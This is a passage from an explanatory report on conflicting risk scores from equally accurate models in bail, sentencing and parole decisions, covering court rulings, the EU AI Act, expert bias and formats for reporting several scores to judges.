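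Even when places are scarce, switching between competing models may not spread the chances of selection widely. Jain and colleagues simulated a hospital programme using data modelled on real patient records. In one set of simulations, the programme had 250 places for 1,000 patients, of whom about 320 qualified because they would have at least two chronic illnesses the following year. The researchers created competing models in four ways, such as using different inputs or resampling the training data. Depending on the method, 10% to 30% of the qualified patients were not selected by any model.

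They also tested a lottery near the cut-off. Three-quarters of the places went to the patients with the highest predictions. A weighted lottery distributed the rest among the next patients in the ranking, with two candidates for each place. About 86.9% of the selected patients qualified, compared with 87.3% to 87.7% when the competing models filled every place. The lottery lowered this share only slightly, but it also changed few results. Two draws gave 94% of patients the same result, while two competing models agreed on 95% to 99%.

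Jain and colleagues argue that selections could vary much more without loss. There are more than 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 qualified applicants. But a decision-maker doesn't know who is qualified when making the selection, so the count shows how many good selections the models overlook without showing how to find them.

Random choice has further drawbacks for courts because two defendants with identical records could receive different recommendations, and a random draw is a poor explanation for stricter conditions. The expected error rate of random choice is also only the average of the models' error rates.

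Supporters can reply that ordinary practice involves similar luck, because the developer could just as reasonably have released another model. Meyer and colleagues see no mathematical difference between the two for someone whom a model assesses only once. But a fixed model gives people with the same inputs the same score, and lawyers can examine it before a hearing.

### Withholding the score

A court system could instead withhold the score whenever the models conflict. Cooper and colleagues propose a combined model that makes no prediction for people with low self-consistency. In the running example, only one of the three pairs of instruments agrees about the defendant, so self-consistency is 0.33 and the judge would probably receive no score.

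The argument for withholding a recommendation is that it is weak evidence if it changes with the choice of model, and it may look more precise than it is. The judge may also know something that the instruments didn't account for, such as that the defendant has just started a job.

But withholding the score also discards information. The three instruments disagree about the threshold, but their estimates for the defendant all fall between 28% and 55%. That range could help a judge who would otherwise have no estimate.

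Meyer and colleagues point out that abstaining often amounts to an unfavourable decision, as when a bank that doesn't decide on a loan application has in effect refused it. If local policy sent every defendant without a score to a detention hearing, withholding scores could be harsher than the highest-score rule. A court system would need to specify what happens to these defendants before it began withholding scores.

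The judge's own estimate may be no better. Singh and Castillo cite research showing that lay people and experts tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending. If judges do the same, withholding scores could lead to more restrictions on the people whose risk is hardest to assess.

If the Catalan prisons withheld every score on which the 78 models did not all agree, about 560 of the 1,881 people in the test group would have no score. Meyer and colleagues suggest combining models to reduce the conflicts, then referring only the remaining cases to a person. But they warn that combining models can hide the original conflict and make a result harder to challenge.

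### How lay people judge the rules

Meyer and colleagues surveyed 358 adults in the United States about rules for settling conflicts between models. Each participant read about one of eight uses of AI, including tumour detection, tax audits, job probation and airline upgrades. None of the eight involved criminal justice. Participants learned that two equally good models sometimes disagreed, then made eight choices between pairs of rules. Some options carried a small cost, such as a $5 fee.

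The table shows roughly how often participants chose each rule when it was one of the two options. A rule that people neither liked nor disliked would score 50%.

| Rule when the two models disagree | Chosen |
|---|---|
| A human expert decides | 80% |
| Train a more complex model and use its result | 60% |
| Give the person the favourable outcome | 58% |
| Use the original model | 42% |
| Give the person the unfavourable outcome | 33% |
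| Choose at random | 28% |

The preference for a human expert was about 10 percentage points stronger in high-stakes tasks. Meyer and colleagues also asked an open question before showing the list of options, and 244 of the 358 participants suggested involving a person, so the list alone didn't create the preference.

The lowest-score rule corresponds to giving the person the favourable outcome, which survey participants chose more often than not. Support for that outcome was weaker when the model was used to assign a punishment, such as job probation, rather than a benefit. The unfavourable outcome, which corresponds to the highest-score rule, was 18 points more popular in punitive tasks than in the others, although high stakes made it less popular. The survey therefore gives only limited reason to expect public support for the lowest-score rule in bail or parole decisions.

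Participants had clear preferences among the rules, but learning about the conflict did not significantly change how fair they considered the AI system overall. On a seven-point scale, their ratings of its decisions fell by about 0.12 points, and their ratings of whether using it was appropriate rose by about 0.13.

The most popular option, letting a human decide, is also the hardest to apply in a courtroom. In the survey, the human expert decided only the cases on which the models disagreed, but a judge decides every case. Letting a human decide could therefore mean either showing the judge all the scores or withholding them. The survey did not include a question about which of these participants preferred.

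## What the law requires courts and defendants to be told about risk scores

A defendant who doesn't know that risk scores conflict can't invoke any rule for settling the conflict. The leading American and Canadian rulings on risk scores and the European Union's AI Act all require someone to disclose or check certain things about the instrument in use, but none expressly requires anyone to tell a judge or a defendant that another sound instrument gives a different score.

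### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. According to the judgment in FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the report prepared for his sentencing included a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge still cited his high COMPAS scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and his record on supervision, when ruling out probation.

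Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that using COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because he couldn't check its secret formula, its scores described groups and not him, and the formula took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in July 2016. On secrecy, it reasoned that Loomis had seen the same scores as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with them, such as the number of times police had arrested him. He could also use other information to argue that the scores were wrong. The court did not think due process entitled him to know how COMPAS turned the answers into scores.

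The sentencing judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the court accepted this. If a defendant later finds a sound instrument that gives a lower score, a court could similarly conclude that the lower score would not have changed the sentence.

The ruling does restrict how judges use the scores. They may consider COMPAS when setting conditions of supervision, for example, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score can't be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community, and the judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also list these limits and give five written cautions:

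- The company treats COMPAS as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority defendants as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Instruments also need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
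- The developer designed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge could read all five cautions without learning that another sound model gives the defendant a different classification. The cautions are also the same for every defendant. In the earlier example with five competing models, R's classification depends on the choice of model and T's doesn't, but both reports would carry the same warnings, so the judge couldn't tell which score deserved more doubt.

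The ruling allows for a better warning, because the court wanted the list updated as new data became available. Wisconsin could add the share of local defendants for whom a competing model would reverse the recommendation. Different parts of the state used different instruments until 2012, when the corrections department chose COMPAS for its officers statewide. Using a single instrument makes practice more uniform but hides any conflict a second one would have revealed.

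Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but would also have required judges to discuss an instrument's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. Under that rule, a lawyer who produced a conflicting score could reasonably expect the judge to address it. She also thought the court should have accepted a brief from COMPAS's maker, because the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the instrument worked and received few answers.

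### Ewert v. Canada

Canadian law requires the prison service to check its assessment instruments. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, began complaining in 2000 about instruments that developers had built and tested mostly on non-Indigenous people. His case eventually covered five of them, including Static-99, the VRS-SO and the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. Prison staff had used scores from such instruments in decisions about his security level, escorted leave and parole.

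The Correctional Service of Canada has a statutory duty to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is as accurate as possible. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that this duty covers risk scores and that the service had broken it. The service had known since 2000 about concerns over using the five instruments with Indigenous prisoners, and it could have studied them but hadn't. It had tested other instruments on Indigenous prisoners and stopped using those instruments for that group.

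Ewert only had to show that the service had done too little to check whether his scores were wrong. A lower court had required him to prove that they were. To keep using the instruments, the service had to research whether they worked differently for Indigenous people. Depending on the results, it might then have to stop using them for Indigenous prisoners or change how it used them.

Government lawyers argued that a risk score can't be "accurate", only a better or worse predictor. The Court replied that the service must then rely on scores that predict strongly instead of those that predict poorly. A prisoner could use this reasoning to object to a weak instrument when a stronger one is available. It helps less when two instruments predict equally well, because the service could satisfy the duty with either.

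A conflict between scores might still trigger the duty to investigate. The Court noted that a prisoner may in practice have to show some reason to doubt the information, and a large unexplained gap between two instruments could be one. However, the majority did not consider that situation, and two judges thought the statute required only accurate record-keeping.

The court declared that the prison service had broken the law but did not overturn any decision about Ewert, who would have had to challenge each one separately. His constitutional claims failed, partly because nobody had shown how large any bias was. The statute binds the prison service, so it doesn't govern how a sentencing judge uses a score.

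Litigation over the same problem continues. Schofield (2025) reports in *Federal Court of Appeal decision keeps class action alive* that in March 2025 the court upheld a refusal to certify a class action over the classification of Indigenous women as higher risk than they are, but allowed the lead plaintiff to amend her claim. Researchers are also doing more of the kind of testing that the Supreme Court called for. *Assessing Cultural Bias in Recidivism Risk Tools* (2026) examines two instruments used in Quebec and tests whether individual items work the same way for Indigenous and non-Indigenous men.

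### The EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets strict requirements for uses of AI that it lists as high-risk. The list, in Annex III, includes systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess a person's risk of reoffending. The Act counts bodies that carry out criminal penalties, such as prison services, among those authorities. It applies only to AI systems, so it probably doesn't cover a checklist that a psychologist adds up by hand.

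Four of its requirements matter most here:

- The developer must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe performance for particular groups, which is close to what Ewert wanted.
- The system must be robust, which includes coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies.
- The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, resist relying on it automatically, and disregard or override its output.
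- A person whom a decision significantly affects can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

Singh and Castillo treat conflicts between equally accurate models as an obstacle to meeting the Act's consistency requirement. The Act's wording may be narrower, since it refers to inconsistencies within the system or the environment in which it operates, and a competing model that the developer never released arguably belongs to neither. The oversight requirement is a better argument for disclosure, because staff can hardly understand the limits of a score if they don't know that an equally good model would reverse it.

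Disclosure could also come through monitoring. Developers of high-risk systems must keep checking performance after release, and under the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. If the template included ambiguity and discrepancy, developers would have to measure predictive multiplicity regularly.

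As of late 2026, the main requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply to reoffending instruments. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amendment postponing them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national oversight arrangements were late. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

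Instruments already in use may have longer to comply. The 2024 Act gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply, unless a significant design change made the requirements apply sooner. The updated chart in FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) still shows a step in August 2030. RisCanvi could therefore have more than two and a half years longer than a new instrument.

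The start date for the right to an explanation is less clear. The right is outside the postponed chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, which that chapter defines.

### When each side brings its own expert

Courts can also learn about a conflict from the parties. In Ewert's trial, the psychologist Stephen Hart testified for the prisoner that the instruments were more likely than not to work somewhat differently for Indigenous people. Another psychologist, Marnie Rice, testified for the government that the instruments were valid and free of cultural bias. The trial judge generally accepted Hart's evidence and relied on Rice's only where it agreed with his. But Hart could not say whether the bias was small enough to tolerate or profound. The testimony established that the service had a problem to investigate, but not how much to adjust a score.

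Another weakness of the adversarial route is that experts' scores can favour the side that pays them. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised and Static-99R, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

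Evaluators who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, on the psychopathy checklist. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen evaluator from the prosecution group would score the same man higher than a randomly chosen evaluator from the defence group about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference. The effect was smaller on Static-99R, where most items are matters of record and leave less room for judgement.

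The participants were practising experts, so this is direct evidence about the people who produce scores for courts, though not about how judges respond to those scores. Two experts can apparently give different scores even when they use the same instrument on the same file. When experts use different instruments and their scores differ, a court could compare their answers item by item before attributing the difference to the instruments. It could also ask one evaluator to score every instrument without knowing which side made the request.

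The gap grows wider when each side chooses which instrument to present. If the defendant with scores of 28%, 41% and 55% goes to a hearing where each side brings one instrument, the defence will choose A and the prosecution C. The judge will see two scores 27 points apart and may never hear about the 41% between them.

Competing models give the parties even more to choose from. Suppose the models' errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points:

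- Two scores picked without regard to their size differ by 5.6 points on average.
- The lowest and highest of three scores differ by 8.5 points on average.
- The lowest and highest of twenty differ by 18.7 points on average.

Real models share many errors, so the actual gaps would be smaller. But the more models the parties can search, the more their two chosen scores will exaggerate the disagreement.

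### Whether to require disclosure of competing models

A duty to disclose would most help defendants who can't discover a conflict between instruments themselves. Suppose a court uses only instrument B, which scores the defendant at 41%, just above the 40% threshold. The defendant can correct a mistaken conviction date, but can't show that an equally good instrument gives 28%. Singh and Castillo point out that discrimination claims under EU law raise a similar difficulty, because the complainant must first produce evidence that something went wrong. The developer can find competing models much more easily than the defendant can.

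American case law gives partial support for disclosing competing scores. In the earlier decisions that Loomis cited, sentencing judges had relied on reports that the defendants had no chance to refute, supplement or explain. His lawyers argued that a secret formula left him in much the same position. Supporters of disclosure can argue that a defendant needs a competing score to supplement the official one. Opponents can answer that those decisions concern material the judge used, and that a score the judge never saw isn't secret evidence. The opponents' reading fits the Loomis decision better, since the court was satisfied once he and the judge had the same document.

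The added time and money are a weaker objection to using several competing models than to using instruments from different makers. The search that produced Singh and Castillo's 78 RisCanvi checklists took about 60 hours of computing, and scoring another person on all of them takes only addition. Finding out who had reoffended took far more human work, but a developer has to do that for a single model too. A second commercial instrument, by contrast, may require a licence, trained staff and another interview with the defendant.

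Trade secrecy is not much of an obstacle to disclosing that models disagree. A developer can say that a competing model puts the risk at 28% without publishing any model's weights, although the defence would then have to trust the developer's word that the model is sound.

The risk of confusion is more serious. The Wisconsin justices struggled to understand one instrument, even with lawyers on both sides to help them. In the COMPAS data that Watson-Daniels and colleagues studied, at least one competing model changed the estimate by 20 points or more for about half of the people. If the law required disclosure of every such model, judges would receive so many warnings that they might ignore them all, or dismiss risk scores even where the models agree.

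Disclosure can also hurt the person it is meant to help. If someone's official score is 35% and another model gives 48%, the prosecution could use the higher figure to argue for stricter conditions. The *favor rei* principle might justify disclosing only the lower scores, but that would give the judge a one-sided picture of the evidence.

A narrower duty would avoid much of this. The court system could approve a set of models before any case arises and require disclosure only when they disagree about the recommendation. Both sides would then receive every score, so neither could present only the one that best suited its case. In the RisCanvi test group, this rule would have applied to about 30% of people. With a threshold of 40%, it would cover a defendant with scores of 28%, 41% and 55%. It would not cover one with scores of 45%, 58% and 70%, because all three are above the threshold, even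 though they vary almost as widely.

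## Formats for reporting several scores to a judge

A court system that discloses a conflict between scores has to choose how to word it. Researchers have tested how jurors, clinicians, students and some judges respond to several ways of reporting a single score, but they have done much less testing of displays of conflicting scores. Much of the advice below therefore extrapolates from single-score studies.

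### Six ways to report 28%, 41% and 55%

In this example, a defendant's estimated chance of a new arrest within two years is 28% on instrument A, 41% on B and 55% on C, and the court's threshold for stricter conditions is 40%. All three instruments fit the local population. A counts only convictions, B adds age, and C adds both age and unstable housing.

The shortest report gives one combined number, here the mean:

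> Estimated chance of a new arrest within two years: 41%.

The judge learns that the estimate is just over the threshold, but not that the instruments disagree. A defendant with scores of 41%, 41% and 42% would get the same report. The judge will probably think the estimate is more certain than it is. If C's score were five points lower, the mean would fall to 39.7% and the recommendation would change.

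A second format adds the range:

> Estimated chance of a new arrest within two years: 41%. Three instruments gave estimates from 28% to 55%.

When a report gives the range with the mean, the judge can see that at least one instrument puts the defendant below the threshold, but not how the scores are spread within the range. With five instruments, the same mean and range could come from scores of 28%, 41%, 41%, 42% and 55%, or from 28%, 29%, 47%, 48% and 55%. A judge may also mistake the range for a margin of error, like the one in an opinion poll.

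The report could instead show all the scores side by side:

| Instrument | Inputs | Chance of a new arrest within two years | Over 40%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Convictions | 28% | No |
| B | Convictions, age | 41% | Yes |
| C | Convictions, age, housing | 55% | Yes |

A table of all three scores hides the least, but it may encourage the judge to side with the majority as if the scores were independent. All three instruments use the same conviction record, and a wrong date of birth could distort both B and C. The order of the rows may matter too. *The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which trial judges relied on arbitrary reference points. The first score in the table could become one, so a court system should use the same order in every case.

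A band with a flag is quicker to read:

> Risk of a new arrest within two years: HIGH. Approved instruments disagree about this classification.

A report can give the judge a single category, such as "high", and add a flag when the instruments disagree. This format is quick to read, which matters at bail hearings, where a judge may make dozens of decisions in one session. But it doesn't show how large the disagreement is. If "high" means that most of the instruments are over a 40% threshold, scores of 39%, 41% and 42% would produce the same report as scores of 5%, 41% and 90%. The flag could also mislead. In courts that use the Public Safety Assessment, a flag already means that the defendant has a high potential for violence, so a judge used to that system could take the new flag as a warning about the defendant rather than about the score.

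A short narrative can explain the conflict:

> Estimates of the chance of a new arrest within two years range from 28% to 55%. The lowest comes from an instrument that counts only convictions, and the defendant has few. The highest also accounts for his age and unstable housing. With stable housing, the highest estimate would be 44%.

The judge learns which fact to check at the hearing. The last sentence is important because it tests the explanation, so the report writer should rescore the defendant with the housing answer changed rather than guess that housing made the difference. In this example, housing accounts for 11 of the 27 points between A and C. A narrative still leaves out most of the weights, and a judge may read it as a claim that housing causes crime, which a statistical association doesn't establish. A fluent narrative may also be too persuasive, because the judges whom DeMichele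 and colleagues interviewed looked for an underlying story in each case.

In the sixth format, the judge reads the file and records a first view before seeing the scores in one of the other five formats. Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues (2016), in *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania*, used this order with a single score. Their 200 respondents, 24 of them judges, read summaries of six real cases and estimated each person's chance of arrest within three years. They then saw a risk score, estimated again and chose a sentence.

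Recording both views shows how far the scores moved the judge. With three scores, though, a judge can find support for almost any first view. One who wrote down 30% can point to A, and one who wrote down 55% can point to C. Some of the judges in the interviews already treated the PSA mainly as confirmation of a decision they had reached on their own. The form's answer options also need care, because Slovic and Monahan (1995), in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, found that people's probability judgements, including those of forensic clinicians, depended strongly on the response scale. Changing the options could therefore change the first view that a judge records.

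### How readers interpret bands, numbers and graphs

According to Blais and colleagues, practitioners and decision-makers overwhelmingly prefer labels such as "low" and "high" but agree little on what they mean. The same label also corresponds to different rates on different instruments.

A band without a number can also make a person seem more dangerous. Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating violence risk during testimony*, tested several formats on 155 former criminal jurors. Participants predicted the most violence when the testimony gave no absolute reoffending rate, such as when it gave only the label "medium risk". This is a reason to be wary of the band with a flag, although the participants were not judges and each saw only one assessment.

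In *Same Score, Different Message*, Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues (2014) found that people reporting for jury duty perceived a man's risk differently depending on whether they read his Static-99R result as a category, a comparison with other men or a reoffending rate. As background to that study, Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports* describes earlier findings that judges and jurors seem to discount expert opinions that indicate low risk. If the same happens with several scores, a judge would give less weight to A's 28% than to C's 55%, even in a table that presents them equally.

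Giving people numbers doesn't guarantee that they will use them well. *Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard?* (Batastini, Hoeffner and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments in which participants overestimated the risk whatever the format. The second experiment tested ways of helping people apply numerical data, and its 199 participants, mostly undergraduates, overestimated slightly less than those in the first.

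The wording of a number also affects professionals' decisions. *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000) found that clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital when told that "20 out of 100" similar patients would be violent than when told that the patient was "20% likely" to be. One explanation is that readers can picture twenty violent patients more easily than a percentage. *Communicating violence risk* (Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2002) tested this idea by varying how vividly the violent outcome was described. Ruback and colleagues report that psychologists in forensic settings were less willing to release a patient after a vivid description than after a bland one.

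These experiments measured which wording made clinicians stricter but don't establish which led to better decisions, so they can't settle whether a court should use percentages or frequencies. They do give a strong reason not to mix the two, because a report that put A at "28%" and C at "55 out of 100" could make the gap between them feel larger than it is.

Ruback and colleagues also describe a framing effect. In a 2011 study by Scurich and John, people were more likely to commit a patient when they read that he was 26% likely to be violent than when they read the equivalent statement that he was 74% likely not to be. Printing both "41% have a new arrest" and "59% have no new arrest" for the defendant would avoid choosing a frame for the judge.

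Graphs may help some readers. *Using Graphs to Improve Violence Risk Communication* describes a test of four graphs on 442 undergraduates, who recommended security levels for two offenders one risk category apart. A decision counted as effective if the higher-risk offender got the stricter security. Among students who were less comfortable with numbers, a bar graph of probabilities produced the clearest distinction between the two offenders. These results don't show whether three bars for one defendant would be as easy to read.

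Less of the evidence comes from judges themselves. DeMichele and colleagues interviewed judges in three US cities that had adopted the PSA early. One judge wanted to see how often people with a given score appear in court, rather than failure rates. Some wanted proof that the instrument worked on local data. Another judge guessed that judges are right 50% of the time, the tool 60%, and the two together 80%. The researchers didn't measure these rates, but the guess shows how much a judge may assume about accuracy if the report leaves it out.

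Interviews show which formats judges prefer, but a judge who prefers a one-word band could still make worse decisions with it. *The Communication of Risk to Legal Decision-Makers* (2024), a handbook chapter, notes that few studies have examined how judges, juries and other legal decision-makers interpret risk messages. The format experiments above each used a report of one assessment, so none tested a range across models, a conflict flag or a narrative about why scores differ.

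### Why a range across models is not a confidence interval

A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true figure in 95% of repeated samples. In risk assessment, that figure is the rate for a group. Suppose 1,000 past defendants had the same score on instrument B as the current defendant, and 410 of them had a new arrest within two years. The 95% confidence interval for that group's rate is about 38% to 44%. With 10,000 people and the same rate, it would narrow to about 40% to 42%.

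It is unknown how often a range like 28% to 55% contains the true rate, because A, B and C are not a random sample of instruments. More data may not narrow the range, because A and C place the defendant in different groups and each can be accurate for its own group. A fourth instrument could only widen the range or leave it unchanged.

A narrow range can be just as misleading. In the earlier example of two calibrated instruments, people with both a long record and unstable housing scored 55% on each. The range had no width, but 70% of them had a new arrest.

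### The dispute over margins of error for one person

Even if a judge understands that the range of scores isn't a margin of error, an expert may tell the court that each score has an enormous margin of error for this defendant. The argument goes back to a 2007 article by the forensic psychologists Stephen Hart and David Cooke and their colleague Christine Michie. Imrey and Dawid reconstruct it in detail in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015).

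Hart, Michie and Cooke used published data on the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts people into nine categories. In the fifth category, 41 of 116 people, or 35%, committed another violent act. To find the margin of error, they used a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of people observed, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p at 35% and n at 116, the formula gives 27% to 44%, which Hart and colleagues accepted as the interval for the group. They then kept p at 35%, set n to 1, and got 3% to 91%, which they presented as the margin of error for one member of the group. They concluded that the results were "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

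If they were right, a judge could ignore the conflict between 28% and 55%, because neither score would provide useful information about the defendant. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) pointed out in *Authors' reply* that these instruments inform life-and-death decisions about individuals.

The statisticians Imrey and Dawid argue that the calculation is invalid. The formula requires observed outcomes for n people. One person either reoffends or doesn't, so the observed share for a single person can be 0% or 100% but never 35%. The formula also estimates the group's rate whatever the value of n, and a smaller sample only makes that estimate less precise. It is also unreliable for a sample of one. When the true risk is 20%, its supposed 95% interval contains the true value only 80% of the time.

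Their deeper objection is that no formula could extract an individual's own risk from such data. They ask the reader to imagine two very different populations:

- In the first, everyone has a 60% chance of reoffending.
- In the second, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the other 40% never will.

If a researcher draws two people at random from either population, the chance that both reoffend is 36% (0.6 × 0.6), the chance that exactly one does is 48%, and the chance that neither does is 16%. The two populations also have matching probabilities for larger samples. A researcher who observes each person's outcome once therefore can't tell whether everyone shares the same risk or whether individual risks lie at the two extremes.

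Repeated observations of one person would distinguish that person's own risk from a group's rate. A doctor can estimate a patient's own risk of migraine by counting the weeks with and without an attack, but a court can't release a defendant repeatedly to see what happens. Imrey and Dawid conclude that an interval for an individual's own risk is impossible to calculate from these data, rather than merely wide. They call a score "individualized" instead of "individual" because it is the rate for a group of people who resemble the defendant on certain inputs.

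In a 2013 article, Hart and Cooke tried other methods. They fitted a model with four inputs to data on 90 men, 16 of whom reoffended, and again found wide intervals. Imrey and Dawid reply that these were ordinary intervals for groups of men with the same score. The intervals were wide because the sample was small, and more data would narrow them.

In another reply that Imrey and Dawid cite, Hanson and Howard (2010) point out that reoffending is a yes-or-no outcome. An interval meant to cover 95% of one person's possible outcomes must include both "no" and "yes" whenever the probability of reoffending is between 5% and 95%. An instrument that sorted people into one group with a 10% reoffending rate and another with a 90% rate would be far better than any in use, but everyone in both groups would have the same interval, from 0 to 1. The width of that interval therefore can't measure how good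 an instrument is.

Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, uses a story about pennies to show how group data can inform the probability of a single outcome. Two sisters bet on whether the next penny from one of nine jars comes from the Denver mint. After 618 draws, their results exactly match the figures for the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide. Of the 111 pennies they have drawn from the fourth jar, 19 came from Denver. The next penny will either be from Denver or not, but it would be foolish for the sisters to claim they know nothing about which is more likely. One sister uses the earlier draws to set a price of 17 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the penny is from Denver.

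The other sister would gladly buy at that price. She knows that the share of Denver pennies changes steadily from jar to jar, so she uses the results from all nine jars and estimates the share in the fourth at 16% to 24%. Mossman uses the difference to argue that a probability expresses someone's belief, given their data and assumptions. The sisters' disagreement also resembles one between risk-assessment models, where the same records support two reasonable estimates because the developers made different assumptions.

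The critics of Hart and colleagues have the better statistical argument. A judge shouldn't receive a report with a line such as "41%, margin of error 3% to 91%". But the critics' replies don't prove that a group rate is enough to justify restricting someone's liberty, and Imrey and Dawid take no position on how courts should use these instruments. They also accept that group rates can be imprecise. Only nine people were in the top category of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, and although all nine were violent again, the 95% interval for the group runs from 70% to 100%. Imrey and Dawid add that different instruments may classify the same person differently, and that there may be no objective reason to prefer one instrument over another.

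### Drafting the report

Several rules follow from the misreadings and experiments above. Most are easy to apply, though collecting local outcome data takes more work.

- **State the outcome and the period next to the numbers.** "Risk: 41%" could refer to a missed court date or a violent offence. The report should give every score in the same form, with the share who had the outcome and the share who didn't.
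- **Attach each rate to a group.** Imrey and Dawid trace much of the confusion to phrases such as "her risk", which make a group's rate sound like a property of one person. "Of 100 people with this score, about 41 had a new arrest" is longer but more accurate.
- **Say what the models share.** If two instruments use the same inputs or the same training records, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The report should also give the date of any fact that may have changed, such as housing.
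- **Call the range what it is.** "Estimates from three instruments" is accurate. "Margin of error" and "confidence range" are not.
- **Give the accuracy for cases like this one.** The overall figure can mislead. Suppose a court has outcomes for 1,000 released defendants. The instruments agreed about 800 of them and were right about 600, or 75%. They disagreed about the other 200, and the majority was right about 112, or 56%. The overall accuracy is 71%, but for a defendant on whom the instruments disagree, the relevant figure is 56%.
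- **Name who chose the models, and when.** A judge should weigh three instruments that a court committee approved in advance differently from three that one party picked after seeing the scores. If the committee rejected other instruments, the report should say where to find the reasons.

The accuracy figure needs a definition of "right", which here means that a person over the threshold had a new arrest or a person under it didn't. With only 200 people, the 56% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 63%, so a small county may have to pool several years of data or combine its data with its neighbours'. The figure describes only defendants whom judges released, because detained people had little chance to be arrested again.

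A report that follows these rules could combine the side-by-side format with a short explanation:

> Of every 100 people with the defendant's score on instrument A, about 28 had a new arrest within two years of release and 72 did not. On instrument B, 41 did and 59 did not, and on instrument C, 55 did and 45 did not. All three instruments use his conviction record. B and C also use his age, and only C uses his housing, which he described as unstable on 3 March. With stable housing, C's figure would be 44. Under local policy, the threshold for stricter conditions is 40 in 100, so A is below it and B and C are above it. When these instruments disagreed about released defendants in this county, the majority was right 56% of the time. When they agreed, they were right 75% of the time. The court's pretrial committee approved all three in January, before this case began, and its reasons are on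 file with the clerk.

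## How people decide when models agree or disagree

Even with a carefully drafted report, the judge must decide how much it matters that two instruments agree or disagree. The value of agreement as confirmation depends on how accurate the instruments are and how often they make the same mistakes. Nearly all of the evidence below on how people respond to agreement comes from lay participants, not judges.

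### What agreement is worth

Suppose half of a group of defendants will be arrested again, and a model sorts the group into high and low risk. It correctly classifies 70% of those who will be arrested again and 70% of those who won't. Among the defendants it classifies as high risk, the odds of a new arrest are 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33 to 1, which is a probability of 70%.

Now add a second model with the same accuracy. If the two models' errors are independent and both class a defendant as high risk, the odds multiply:

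(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.7 / 0.3) = 5.44.

If the odds of an outcome start even and one model's prediction raises its probability to 70%, that prediction has multiplied the odds by 2.33. When a second, equally accurate and independent model agrees, the probability rises to 84%. If the second model is a copy of the first, the probability stays at 70%. When two independent models disagree, one prediction multiplies the odds by 2.33 and the other divides them by 2.33, so the odds return to even.

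This example started from even odds. In general, a conflict between equally accurate models returns the odds to the base rate. If 30% of the group will have a new arrest, a high-risk result from one model raises the probability to 50%, a second independent one raises it to 70%, and a conflict leaves it at 30%. A judge who took that conflict to mean a 50% chance would overestimate the defendant's risk. If one model is more accurate, a conflict shifts the odds towards its result. Starting from even odds, a model with 80% accuracy has a 68% chance of being right when it conflicts with an independent model that has 65% accuracy.

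Competing models trained on the same records lie somewhere between independence and copying. Suppose each of two models is right about a share p of people, and they agree about a share a. When they agree, their chance of being right is

1/2 + (p − 1/2) / a.

When two equally accurate models disagree, each must be right half the time, so any accuracy above 50% must come from the people they agree about. The independent models in the example agree about 58% of people, and the formula gives an accuracy of 84% for that group. Two copies of the same model agree about everyone, so the formula gives 70%.

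The RisCanvi models that Singh and Castillo started from misclassified about 35% of their test group, and pairs of their 78 checklists agreed on about 91% of people on average. If both figures apply to the same pair of checklists, the two are right about 66% of the time when they agree, barely better than the 65% for one checklist alone. If the checklists' errors were independent, the figure would be about 78%.

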